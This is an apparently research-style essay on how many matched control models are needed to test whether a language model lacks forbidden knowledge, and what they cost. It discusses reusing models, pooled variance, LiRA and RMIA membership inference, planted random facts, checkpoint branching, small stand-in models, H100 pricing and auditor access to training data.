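Setting a threshold at the highest of 19 control scores takes 19 full training runs, each with the recipe of the model under test. Researchers who study unlearning and privacy also need many training runs, and they reduce the training by reusing trained models, pooling estimates of the spread, or replacing random models with random pieces of text. A tester could also branch several controls from one partly trained model, or train smaller models. Each of these methods leaves out some of the variation between full training runs, so a tester needs to know what is missing before relying on the threshold.

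### Reusing the same models

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that tested unlearning methods. The task used an image classifier that estimated people's age groups from photographs. Teams submitted programs to make it forget the people in about 2% of its training images. The organizers ran each program 512 times and compared the unlearned models with 512 classifiers retrained without those images.

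The retrained classifiers depend on the recipe and the data to be forgotten, but not on the unlearning method, so one set could be used for all 1,923 submissions. Someone testing for absent knowledge can likewise reuse one set of control models for every attack and every model trained with the same recipe.

The scoring shows why the competition needed so many models. For each forgotten image, the organizers recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct age group, then tried many thresholds for telling unlearned models from retrained ones. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that a threshold mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. They combined the two error rates into

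ε = max{log[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR]},

where δ is a small constant. If both error rates are 20% and δ is negligible, ε is log 4, or about 1.4. The organizers kept the largest ε for each image, because good unlearning should withstand the best attack. They gave fewer points for a larger ε, halving them with each step of 0.5, and averaged the points over all the images. With only ten models in each group, any error rate above zero is at least 10%, so ε could not exceed log 9, or about 2.2, unless a threshold separated the groups perfectly.

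After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues tested how much reusing models affects the scores. They made 20 estimates per method, each using 1,024 models of each kind. In the table, an original model is one trained on all the images, before any unlearning.

| Set-up | Original models | Retrained models | What changes between the 20 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full** | 20,480 | 20,480 | All the models are new |
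| **Bootstrap** | 8,192 | 8,192 | A new random draw of 1,024 from each pool, with replacement |
| **Reuse-N-N** | 1,024 | 1,024 | Unlearning runs again on the same original models |
| **Reuse-N-1** | 1 | 1,024 | Unlearning runs again, always on the same original model |

The first three set-ups gave similar scores and ranked the methods in the same order. Reuse-N-1, which the competition had used, gave too low a score to a method called Fanchuan. Fanchuan adds no random noise, so its results vary little when every run starts from the same original model. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that these results fail to cover the range of retrained models, especially if the starting model is an unlucky choice. Most of the variance comes from training, as with the deterministic methods that Lanyon and colleagues tested, and using a single starting model leaves it out.

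The organizers had also chosen each threshold on the same models they then scored, which makes an attack look stronger than it is. When Triantafillou and colleagues chose thresholds on one set of 1,024 models and scored a fresh set, every method appeared to forget somewhat better, but the ranking stayed the same. Changing the number of models in the fresh set made little difference. Bootstrap scores moved closer to those of the full set-up when the pool was larger, but not when more draws were made from the same pool.

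An error that raises every score does no harm in a competition, which only ranks the methods, but it could change the verdict of an absence test, which compares one score with a threshold. The bootstrap is also much less useful with ten controls than with 8,192. Redrawing from ten scores never produces a score higher than the highest of the ten, and the threshold depends on how often such scores occur.

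### Pooling the variance

A tester with few controls can estimate the mean of their scores fairly well, but not the standard deviation. Carlini and colleagues had the same difficulty with their Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which tests whether a model trained on a particular image. One version uses only reference models that did not train on the image, like the controls in an absence test. It calculates

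Λ = 1 − P(*Z* > φ), where *Z* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

Here φ is the tested model's confidence in the correct label, on the log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] scale, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of φ among the reference models. If Λ is above 0.999 and the bell curve fits, fewer than one in 1,000 models that had not seen the image should be this confident.

Carlini and colleagues pooled the variance by keeping a separate mean (μ) for each image but using a single variance (σ²) for all of them. This helped when they had few reference models, but with 1,024 it lowered the share of training images detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 8.4% to 7.9%.

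Suppose a tester has *m* earlier absence tests with *n* controls each, and *Z*ᵢⱼ is the score of control *i* on test *j*. The pooled variance is

*s*² = Σⱼ Σᵢ (*Z*ᵢⱼ − *Z̄*ⱼ)²/[*m*(*n* − 1)],

where *Z̄*ⱼ is the mean for test *j*. Subtracting each test's own mean prevents a difference in difficulty between tests from counting as a difference between seeds.

A tester who knew the spread exactly would still need controls to estimate the mean for the new test. With five controls and a known standard deviation σ, the 5% prediction limit is 1.645 × √(1 + 1/5), or 1.80, standard deviations above the mean. Without pooling, when σ is estimated from the five controls alone, the multiplier is 2.34. With three controls, knowing σ lowers the multiplier from 3.37 to 1.90.

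Pooling fails if the tests have different spreads. If the true standard deviation for the new test is twice the pooled one, the limit of 1.80 gives a false-positive rate of 21% instead of 5%. If it is half the pooled one, the rate falls to about 0.05%, and the test misses more models that have the knowledge. Narrow tests can have a much larger spread than broad ones, so a tester should pool only across tests of a similar length, format and subject.

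The tests also need different controls. If the same five models are used for 1,000 tests, the formula appears to give 4,000 degrees of freedom, but there are still only five training seeds. Five models that happen to be unusually similar may score similarly on every test, and pooling would then give an estimate of the spread that is too small and seems more precise than it is.

More recent results with image classifiers suggest that a shared variance can help even when reference models are plentiful. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) trained 256 models for each setting, leaving each image out of the training data for 128 of them. The table shows the percentage of training images that the version of LiRA above detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where random guessing would also detect 0.1%.

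| Image collection and training method | Separate variance for each image | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ordinary training** | 3.26 | 4.54 |
| **CIFAR-10, stronger measures against memorization** | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| **CIFAR-10, the same measures and a pretrained model** | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| **CIFAR-100, ordinary training** | 6.04 | 3.91 |
| **CIFAR-100, stronger measures against memorization** | 1.14 | 1.24 |
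| **CIFAR-100, the same measures and a pretrained model** | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The shared variance did better in five of the six settings but clearly worse in the sixth, so a tester can't assume that it will help with a new kind of model.

These detection rates use thresholds fitted to the tested model's own data. Jebreel and colleagues also set thresholds from the reference models alone, as an absence tester must. They tested each of the 256 models in turn, using the median of the thresholds fitted to the other 255. In one CIFAR-10 setting, with a separate variance for each image, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. The standard deviation between tested models was 0.466%, or 14 times that average, which suggests that a few models produced most of the false positives. A shared variance often gave lower false-positive rates. The target was extreme, but the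 result illustrates how far the actual rate can be from the target when there are too few reference models to check it.

### Reference models for language models

LiRA also works on language models, but it needs many reference models there too. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports attacks on GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained thousands of reference models for these attacks. On models with 140 million parameters, LiRA distinguished training texts from other texts with an AUC of 0.594 with four reference models and 0.678 with 64.

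A rival attack called RMIA gets more out of a few reference models by also comparing the text with other texts. It first calculates

α(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*f̄*(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) is the tested model's score for text *x* and *f̄*(*x*) is the reference models' average. It does the same for a large collection of other texts *z*, and its final score is the share of them for which α(*x*)/α(*z*) reaches a chosen level. With four reference models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643, well above LiRA's. With 64, it reached only 0.658 and fell behind. It also needs at least 10,000 comparison texts to work at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

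An absence tester could apply this idea by comparing a model's lead over its controls on the forbidden subject with its lead on other subjects. This would remove differences in general ability, which affect all subjects. The tester would still need controls to measure the remaining spread, because a seed can happen to make a model better at the forbidden subject alone.

RMIA reduces the number of reference models required but does not eliminate them. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still describes retraining as the main obstacle to routine use of such attacks.

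### Random items in place of random models

For some kinds of knowledge, a tester can get an exact false-positive rate from a single model. The method comes from research on how writers could prove that a company trained a model on their work. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference usually can't prove this because the writers have no control models. The writers don't know the company's training data or methods, and even if they did, they couldn't afford to retrain a large model.

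The solution is to randomize the text instead of the model. Suppose a news site lists 100 code strings, picks one at random and hides it in an article. If a model later predicts that string better than the other 99, the site concludes that the model trained on the article. The false-positive rate is at most 1%. The rank rule would need 99 control models to guarantee the same limit.

In general, the test is positive if the hidden string ranks among the best *k* of *M*, and the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*M*. The proof has three steps:

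1. Take any model that did not train on the hidden string. At most *k* of the *M* strings can be among its best *k*.
2. The lottery took no account of the model, and the model's training did not depend on the lottery. The chance that the hidden string is one of those *k* is therefore at most *k*/*M*.
3. This holds for every such model, including the strange ones, so averaging over training seeds gives the same limit.

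The seed-to-seed spread does not matter because the test never compares the model with another model. A seed may produce a model that strongly prefers one string, but the random draw is unlikely to have picked that string.

A developer can use this method to check a filter or an unlearning procedure. For example, they could invent 20 facts about imaginary viruses, write ten versions of each, and draw one version of each at random. The developer then plants the drawn versions in documents that the filter should remove, or that the model should later forget. A model that was never trained on them has a one in ten chance of ranking the planted version of each fact first. It will rank five or more of the 20 planted versions first only 4.3% of the time, so five is a suitable threshold for a 5% test. If the test includes a fine-tuning attack, the attack must not use the planted versions or anything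 that depends on the draw.

The 20 separate draws also protect against randomly choosing a string that all models predict easily. If that string were the only one drawn, every never-exposed model would test positive, and testing ten models would not give ten independent results.

The method requires facts drawn from a list of equally plausible alternatives, so it does not work for a whole natural subject such as virology. A tester could write false versions of each fact and match them carefully in length and style, but the versions would still not be equally plausible, because a model trained on general biology might score the true one higher without having been trained on that fact.

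Facts also influence documents other than their main sources. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that Harry Potter's name was chosen by lottery and could just as easily have been "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews, news stories and encyclopedia articles about him. A fair comparison would require rewriting all those texts for Leo Osborne and retraining the model. Virology similarly influences medical advice, epidemic news and textbooks on other subjects, some of which will remain in the training data after filtering.

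If a model fails to recall planted facts, that is only indirect evidence that it lacks knowledge of the real subject. The failure may show that a filter removed the documents containing the planted facts, but real facts can appear in thousands of other documents, and a model can infer some of them from related knowledge. The planted facts should be as common in the data, and as easy to learn, as the facts they represent.

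Zhang and colleagues describe a related method that works with real documents. The documents' owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then rewrites the documents to use more words from one list. A model trained on them becomes slightly more likely to use those words, which can be detectable when as little as 5% of its training text is watermarked this way. A developer could watermark copies of virology papers to check whether they got through a filter. The test would not detect virology that the model had learned from other sources.

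If a model recites a long, unusual passage word for word, that also shows, without any control models, that the passage was in its training data, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance. But failure to recite is weak evidence of absence. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* reports that 713 of the 1,000 texts LiRA flagged most strongly were in the training data, but that the researchers could not extract any of them with a meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

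### Branching controls from a shared checkpoint

For a natural subject, testers still need control models, but the models could share part of their training. A tester could train one model on filtered data, save a checkpoint 80% of the way through, and continue from it ten times, with the remaining data in a different order each time. This would produce ten controls using the compute of 2.8 full runs.

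The branches share their initial weights and the first 80% of training, so the spread in their scores reflects only what happened after the checkpoint, just as the spread across repeated attacks on one control reflects only noise in the attack. If early training made the shared checkpoint unusually good or bad at the test, all ten scores will be too high or too low together.

Suppose early training contributes a standard deviation of 3 points and late training a standard deviation of 2 points, independently. Scores from fully separate runs then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 points, but scores from branches of one checkpoint have a standard deviation of only 2. If scores follow bell curves, then averaged over possible checkpoints, a 5% prediction limit calculated from ten branches wrongly flags about 22% of never-exposed models from separate runs, and one calculated from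 unlimited branches flags 24%. If the tester's checkpoint happens to produce branches that score 3 points below average, the limit from unlimited branches wrongly flags 47%.

The answers of different PolyPythias seeds grew no more alike after about step 10,000 of 143,000, so early differences can persist. Branches that split from a run after that point would probably keep many of that run's answers. The two failing runs at 410 million parameters also deviated from the others long before their scores dropped, so ten branches from a late checkpoint of such a run might all be bad controls.

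Branches that split off very early may vary nearly as much as separate runs. The mislabeled Pythia models that Tang and colleagues examined differed at first only because of a leftover gradient, yet their final weights were about as far apart as those of models with different data orders. But splitting near the start saves almost no compute, and distance between weights does not measure the spread of test scores. To find out how late branches can split and still vary about this much, a tester would have to compare separate runs with branches split at several points, all on the same absence test.

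Controls can start from a shared checkpoint when the tested model also started from it. Suppose a developer has a checkpoint that has never seen the forbidden subject and wants to know whether the subject entered the data afterwards. The developer trains the controls from that checkpoint on data known to be clean, with the same recipe and new seeds. If the tested model's data were clean too, it is exchangeable with the controls, and the rank rule works. Variation from training before the checkpoint does not matter because all the models share that training.

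However, this comparison can't detect forbidden text that the model was trained on before the checkpoint, because the controls were trained on it too. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that the checkpoint wasn't trained on such text, such as a comparison with fully independent controls.

Using several checkpoints is a compromise. Four branches from each of three independent runs give twelve scores, and the differences between the three groups help show how much early training matters. But because the twelve scores come from only three independent starts, a tester who puts *n* = 12 into the rank rule or the prediction limit will overstate the evidence.

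### Small models as stand-ins

Small models need little enough compute that many seeds can be trained, and some PolyPythias results suggest that they behave much like larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues compared how probe results changed during training at five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they combined the results for all seven language tasks at every checkpoint into one series, then correlated these series between sizes. The average correlation was 0.99 for the probe's macro-F1 score, 0.98 for the codelength ratio, and 0.94 for a measure of how much the probe changed from one checkpoint to the next.

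They conclude that the stability of small models' internal representations is a good guide to that of larger models. This is true of the average course of learning, but a tester can't use it to infer how much seeds differ at the end of training. The correlations are high because probes at all model sizes improve at about the same steps and do well or badly on the same tasks.

An invented example shows how little the seed spread affects such a correlation. Suppose the average scores in the series have a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks and checkpoints and are the same for small and large models. Seeds add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for the small models and 3 points for the large ones. The correlation between a small model's series and a large model's series is still about 0.99, but a threshold based on the small models' spread would be much too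 low for the large models, whose spread is six times as wide.

Another PolyPythias result shows a difference of this kind. Van der Wal and colleagues recorded when each run moved from one of the five states in its training map to the next. The table gives the standard deviation of that time across seeds, in thousands of training steps, excluding the two failed runs.

| Parameters | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
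|---|---|---|---|---|
| **14 million** | 0.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| **31 million** | 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| **70 million** | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| **160 million** | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| **410 million** | 22.6 | 24.1 | 20.9 | 4.9 |

The timing became more consistent at 160 million parameters, then much less consistent at 410 million, which nobody could have predicted from the smaller models. The timing of these states is not a test score, but the failed runs, which did affect scores, also occurred only at the largest size.

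Other evidence on how spread changes with model size is mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models' predictions became more alike late in training, which suggests less spread. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* reports that the share of training texts detected varied more for larger models. The researchers trained models of several sizes on the same amount of data and repeated the attack 16 times at each size, with a new tested model and 128 new reference models each time. A tester therefore has no general factor for converting a small model's spread into a large model's.

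Testers can still use small models to develop the test, for example to find that a probe gives erratic results, that a question set is too short, or that scores tend to form two clusters. Small models can also help testers recognize failed runs. van der Wal and colleagues fitted their model of training states to runs with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters, then applied it to the 410-million-parameter runs. The states explained 96% to 97% of the variance in those runs' final accuracy, mostly by identifying the two failed runs. States from the 14-million-parameter runs explained only 18%. Even the successful predictions needed checkpoints from the large runs, so the small models did not remove the need to train the large ones.

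The safest way to estimate the spread from small models is to train many seeds at several small sizes and at least a few at full size. The full-size controls provide the mean for the threshold and a rough check on the spread. If their scores differ more than expected from the small models, the tester should set the threshold from the full-size controls alone, even though that threshold will be higher and the test will miss more knowledge.

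## What the control models cost

A control follows the recipe of the model under test, so each one costs about as much to train as that model did. For *n* controls with *W* parameters each, trained on *D* tokens, the cost is roughly

cost = *n* × *h* × 6*WD*/(3600 × *uF*).

The numerator 6*WD* is the number of arithmetic operations in one training run. For each token, every parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the program works out how to change the weights. *F* is the chip's maximum speed in operations per second, and *u* is the utilization, the share of that speed that goes into useful work. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours, and *h* is the hourly price of one chip.

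### Speed and price

Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 989 trillion operations per second in the number format typically used for training. At 40% utilization, it does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour.

O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail to check that assumption. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models used 8.32*WD* operations per run instead of 6*WD*, mainly because the training program discarded intermediate results to save memory and then recomputed them. Each chip ran at 558 trillion operations per second, or 56% of its maximum, and a run took about 15,632 H100-hours. Because some of those operations were repeats, useful utilization was 56% × 6/8.32, or about 41%. A tester who combined the 56% with 6*WD* would budget only 11,300 hours per run and run out with more than a quarter of the controls untrained.

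Small models often use large chips less efficiently, so they may cost more than the formula gives. The formula also covers only pretraining, but controls for a chat model need its post-training too.

The hourly price is less certain than the speed. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of rental prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces, and the index puts the H100 at $2.82 an hour. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated that month, listed Amazon's price for reserved blocks of H100s at $5.97. The same 16,000-hour control would therefore cost $44,000 at the transaction price and $95,000 at Amazon's.

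Waiting for prices to fall is risky. The typical range of contract prices in the index's published history rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise as demand for AI models jumped. Switching to newer chips may save more than waiting. The index's publisher lists Nvidia's B200 at $3.68 an hour, but the chip's maximum speed is about 2.3 times the H100's, so each operation would cost about 40% less at the same utilization.

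### Three scales

The table uses $2.82 an hour and 40% utilization for the first two rows. By the earlier rank formulas, 19 controls give an average false-positive rate of 5%, 59 give 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, and 299 give 95% confidence that it is at most 1%.

| Model under test | H100-hours per control | One control | 19 controls | 59 controls | 299 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
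| **410 million parameters, 300 billion tokens** | 520 | $1,500 | $28,000 | $86,000 | $440,000 |
| **6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens** | 16,000 | $45,000 | $860,000 | $2.7 million | $13 million |
| **Frontier model** | Not published | $400 million | $7.6 billion | $24 billion | $120 billion |

Training the smallest model takes 6 × 4.1 × 10⁸ × 3 × 10¹¹, or about 7.4 × 10²⁰, operations. The 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 2.3 × 10²², or 31 times as many, and 59 controls of that size need about 940,000 H100-hours. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 128 H100s, and each run took about five days. A cluster of that size would need 300 days to train 59 controls one after another. Training them all at once would take 7,552 H100s, and the index's price history shows some H100 rental terms as sold out from February to April 2026.

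If one run in five fails, as happened among the ten 410-million-parameter PolyPythias models, a tester has to start about 74 runs to get 59 sound controls. That raises the cost at the smallest scale from $86,000 to about $108,000.

Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, seldom publish parameter and token counts, so the bottom row starts from cost estimates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, counting electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts later estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026, when the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, which gives about $400 million. The figure may well be low, because costs would have risen about 18-fold over the same period if they had grown 2.4-fold a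 year, the rate found in the 2024 study. It is also the cost to an owner of the chips, and a tester who rented them would pay more.

For a frontier developer, a single control is a large but not absurd expense. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, most of which a developer would not have to repeat for a control. Training one control for each released model would have added about 10% to that year's $5 billion, and training 19 for each would have nearly tripled it. A control would also require little new work from staff, who accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of the models that Epoch AI examined in 2024.

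The rank rule at 5% is therefore impractical at this scale. To test a frontier model, a developer has to accept a higher false-positive rate, assume a shape for the distribution of scores, or use one of the cheaper designs despite its gaps.

### What the published collections cost

Reported figures are hard to compare because they are given in hours on different chips. Sellam and colleagues report that each of the 25 MultiBERTs runs took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. Each run took less computation than a 410-million-parameter control, even though its chip-hour figure is more than three times as high. BERT has only about 110 million parameters, and each run trained for two million steps of 256 sequences, each 512 tokens long, which comes to 262 billion tokens. By the formula, that is 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 120 H100-hours. All 25 runs would now cost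 around $9,000.

Van der Wal and colleagues do not report chip-hours for the 45 new PolyPythias runs, which used compute donated by StabilityAI. The formula gives a total of 7,800 H100-hours, about half the compute needed for a single 6.9-billion-parameter control. The nine new runs at 410 million parameters account for 60% of that total. The researchers stopped at that size because their compute was limited and they preferred more seeds to larger models.

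O'Brien and colleagues paid for all their pretraining with a $476,000 contract. At $2.82 an hour, ten controls from one recipe would cost less than that.

O'Brien and colleagues calculate that their most compute-intensive data filter added 0.83% to the operations in a training run. However, the filtering took about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 H100s. If the cluster was reserved for the whole time, that is 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of a training run. Part of the work was searching for listed words, which runs on ordinary processors and is not included in the count of operations. The tester filters the data only once for the whole set of controls, so with 19 controls, even the larger figure adds only about 1% to each.

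The lowest reported figure is for controls made by fine-tuning a pretrained model rather than by pretraining one from scratch. Dorna and colleagues report that an experiment with the 1-billion-parameter model used in OpenUnlearning takes 15 minutes on a graphics processor with 20 gigabytes of memory. Pretraining a model of the same size on 300 billion tokens would take about 1,260 H100-hours, some 5,000 times as long. Fine-tuning is enough for TOFU's invented authors, but it can't produce a control for virology, because the base model's pretraining data already included text on the subject.

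### One budget, three ways to spend it

A budget of 16,000 H100-hours, about $45,000, pays for one full-size control when the model being tested has 6.9 billion parameters. If smaller controls are also trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the same budget pays for ten controls about a third as large or 59 about an eighth as large.

| Controls | Size of each | What they measure | What remains uncontrolled |
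|---|---|---|---|
| **59 small** | 0.9 billion parameters, 72 billion tokens | The spread between seeds, including the upper tail, for small models | The difference between small and full-size models |
| **10 medium** | 2.2 billion parameters, 174 billion tokens | A rough mean and spread for medium models | A smaller difference in size, and the shape of the upper tail |
| **1 full-size** | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | One score from the right recipe | The spread between seeds |

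How much each gap matters depends on how never-exposed models' scores change with size. For example, suppose that scores rise by 2 points for each tenfold increase in training compute and that, at every size, they are normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points.

The medium controls then average 2 points too low, and their 5% prediction limit wrongly flags 22% of never-exposed full-size models. The small controls average 3.5 points too low, and their limit wrongly flags 54%. That is slightly worse than using the single full-size control's score as the threshold, which wrongly flags half. The 59 controls give a precise estimate for small models, but it doesn't apply to the model under test.

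If size didn't affect the scores, the 59 small controls would be by far the best choice, but a tester who trains only one size can't find out whether it does. Splitting the budget between 29 small and five medium controls would show roughly how fast the scores rise with size, and the tester could extend that line to full size. With so few medium controls, the predicted full-size mean would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, as large as the spread between seeds. A 5% threshold would have to be about 4.9 points above the predicted mean, compared with 3.3 if the tester knew the full-size mean and spread exactly. The false-positive rate would still average 5% if the trend is linear and the spread is the same at every size, but the test would miss more models that have the knowledge.

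A budget of $45,000 is not enough for a sound 5% test of this model without strong assumptions about size. The rank rule needs 19 full-size controls, which cost 19 times as much. With only $45,000, I would not trust a verdict close to the threshold under any of these plans.

 A score far above every control would still be good evidence of knowledge.

### Sharing the cost

Almost all of the money goes into training the controls rather than testing them. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues, on 305 million tokens, takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the formula, or nine H100-hours, which cost $25. Running a new attack of this kind on 19 existing controls costs less than $500, compared with $860,000 to train them.

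Developers can therefore save most of the cost by reusing one set of controls for the same subject and recipe. If a developer trains 20 candidate models with one recipe and tests them all against the same 19 controls, the controls cost $43,000 per candidate, slightly less than the candidate itself. But reaching 20 verdicts from one set requires a tolerance bound, which means more controls or a higher threshold.

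Testing takes a larger share of the compute when the models are small. For each MultiBERTs model, Sellam and colleagues spent another 208 GPU-hours and 8 TPU-hours on fine-tuning experiments, including a search for good settings and five repeats.

A single training run can also leave out several subjects. Suppose a developer withholds five subjects from a 6.9-billion-parameter model and wants to test for each at the 5% level. A separate set of 19 controls for each subject would take 95 runs, but 19 runs that leave out all five subjects are enough for all five tests. That saves 76 runs, or about $3.4 million.

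Using the same 19 control models for all five tests links the tests' errors. If those models happen to be poor at using multiple-choice cues, all five thresholds will be too low. The expected number of false positives is the same as with separate controls (5 × 5%, or an average of one for every four never-exposed models tested), but they will tend to fall on the same models. If the tests were independent, a never-exposed model would fail at least one of the five 23% of the time and would almost never fail all of them. If the errors were perfectly linked, it would fail all five 5% of the time and otherwise none. When a model is flagged for both virology and chemistry, the second result is therefore not independent confirmation of the first.

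Leaving out several subjects also changes the recipe. The strong biology filter removed 8.4% of the web documents, and five filters that broad could remove up to 42%. If the model under test lacks all five subjects, its controls should too. But if it lacks only virology, controls that also lack chemistry may set the virology threshold too low, as controls with too strong a filter can.

Another way to share runs is to leave a different selection of subjects out of each one, much as Carlini and colleagues trained each image classifier on a random half of the photographs. With 38 runs, a developer could leave each of the five subjects out of 19 and include it in the other 19. Every subject would then have 19 controls and 19 models with the knowledge, so the developer could measure how often each test fails to detect it. This takes twice as many runs as leaving all five subjects out of 19 runs,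 and the controls for one subject still have knowledge of some of the others, so they match only a tested model with a similar mixture of present and missing subjects.

Published collections of models spread the cost of training over more studies. Sellam and colleagues released theirs partly so that later studies would not have to repeat the training. Models from these collections must still meet the usual matching conditions for controls.

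### Who can train matching controls

Training a matching control takes the original training data as well as money, and developers rarely publish the data for their leading models. An outside auditor who rents the chips still can't remove virology from documents that only the developer has.

Control models trained on similar data may not be close enough to the model being tested, as the MultiBERTs show. Sellam and colleagues worked at Google, where BERT was developed, but the exact data used to train the original model were no longer available. They used a newer collection assembled by the same method and slightly changed the training procedure. The original BERT scored higher than all 25 of their models on QQP, a test of recognizing whether two questions mean the same thing, and lower than all of them on SQuAD, a reading test. If QQP had been an absence test, the rank rule would have given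 the original a *p*-value of 1/26, or about 4%, and flagged it at the 5% level. Sellam and colleagues think chance and the differences in training may both have contributed. They compared the models on several tasks, so one extreme rank is not very surprising, but an auditor who could only approximate the original training would face the same doubt about every positive result.

Auditors therefore depend on developers to train the controls. Before training begins, auditors can still choose the test, the number of controls and the rule for excluding failed runs, and they can later score every finished model themselves. They would also need the records of all the runs, because a developer could train extra controls and hand over only the highest-scoring ones.

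Open data let outsiders train their own controls for small models. Van der Wal and colleagues published the text for every PolyPythias seed, already shuffled, along with the training settings. An outsider could filter that text and train 19 controls for a 410-million-parameter model at a cost of about $28,000, plus the filtering.
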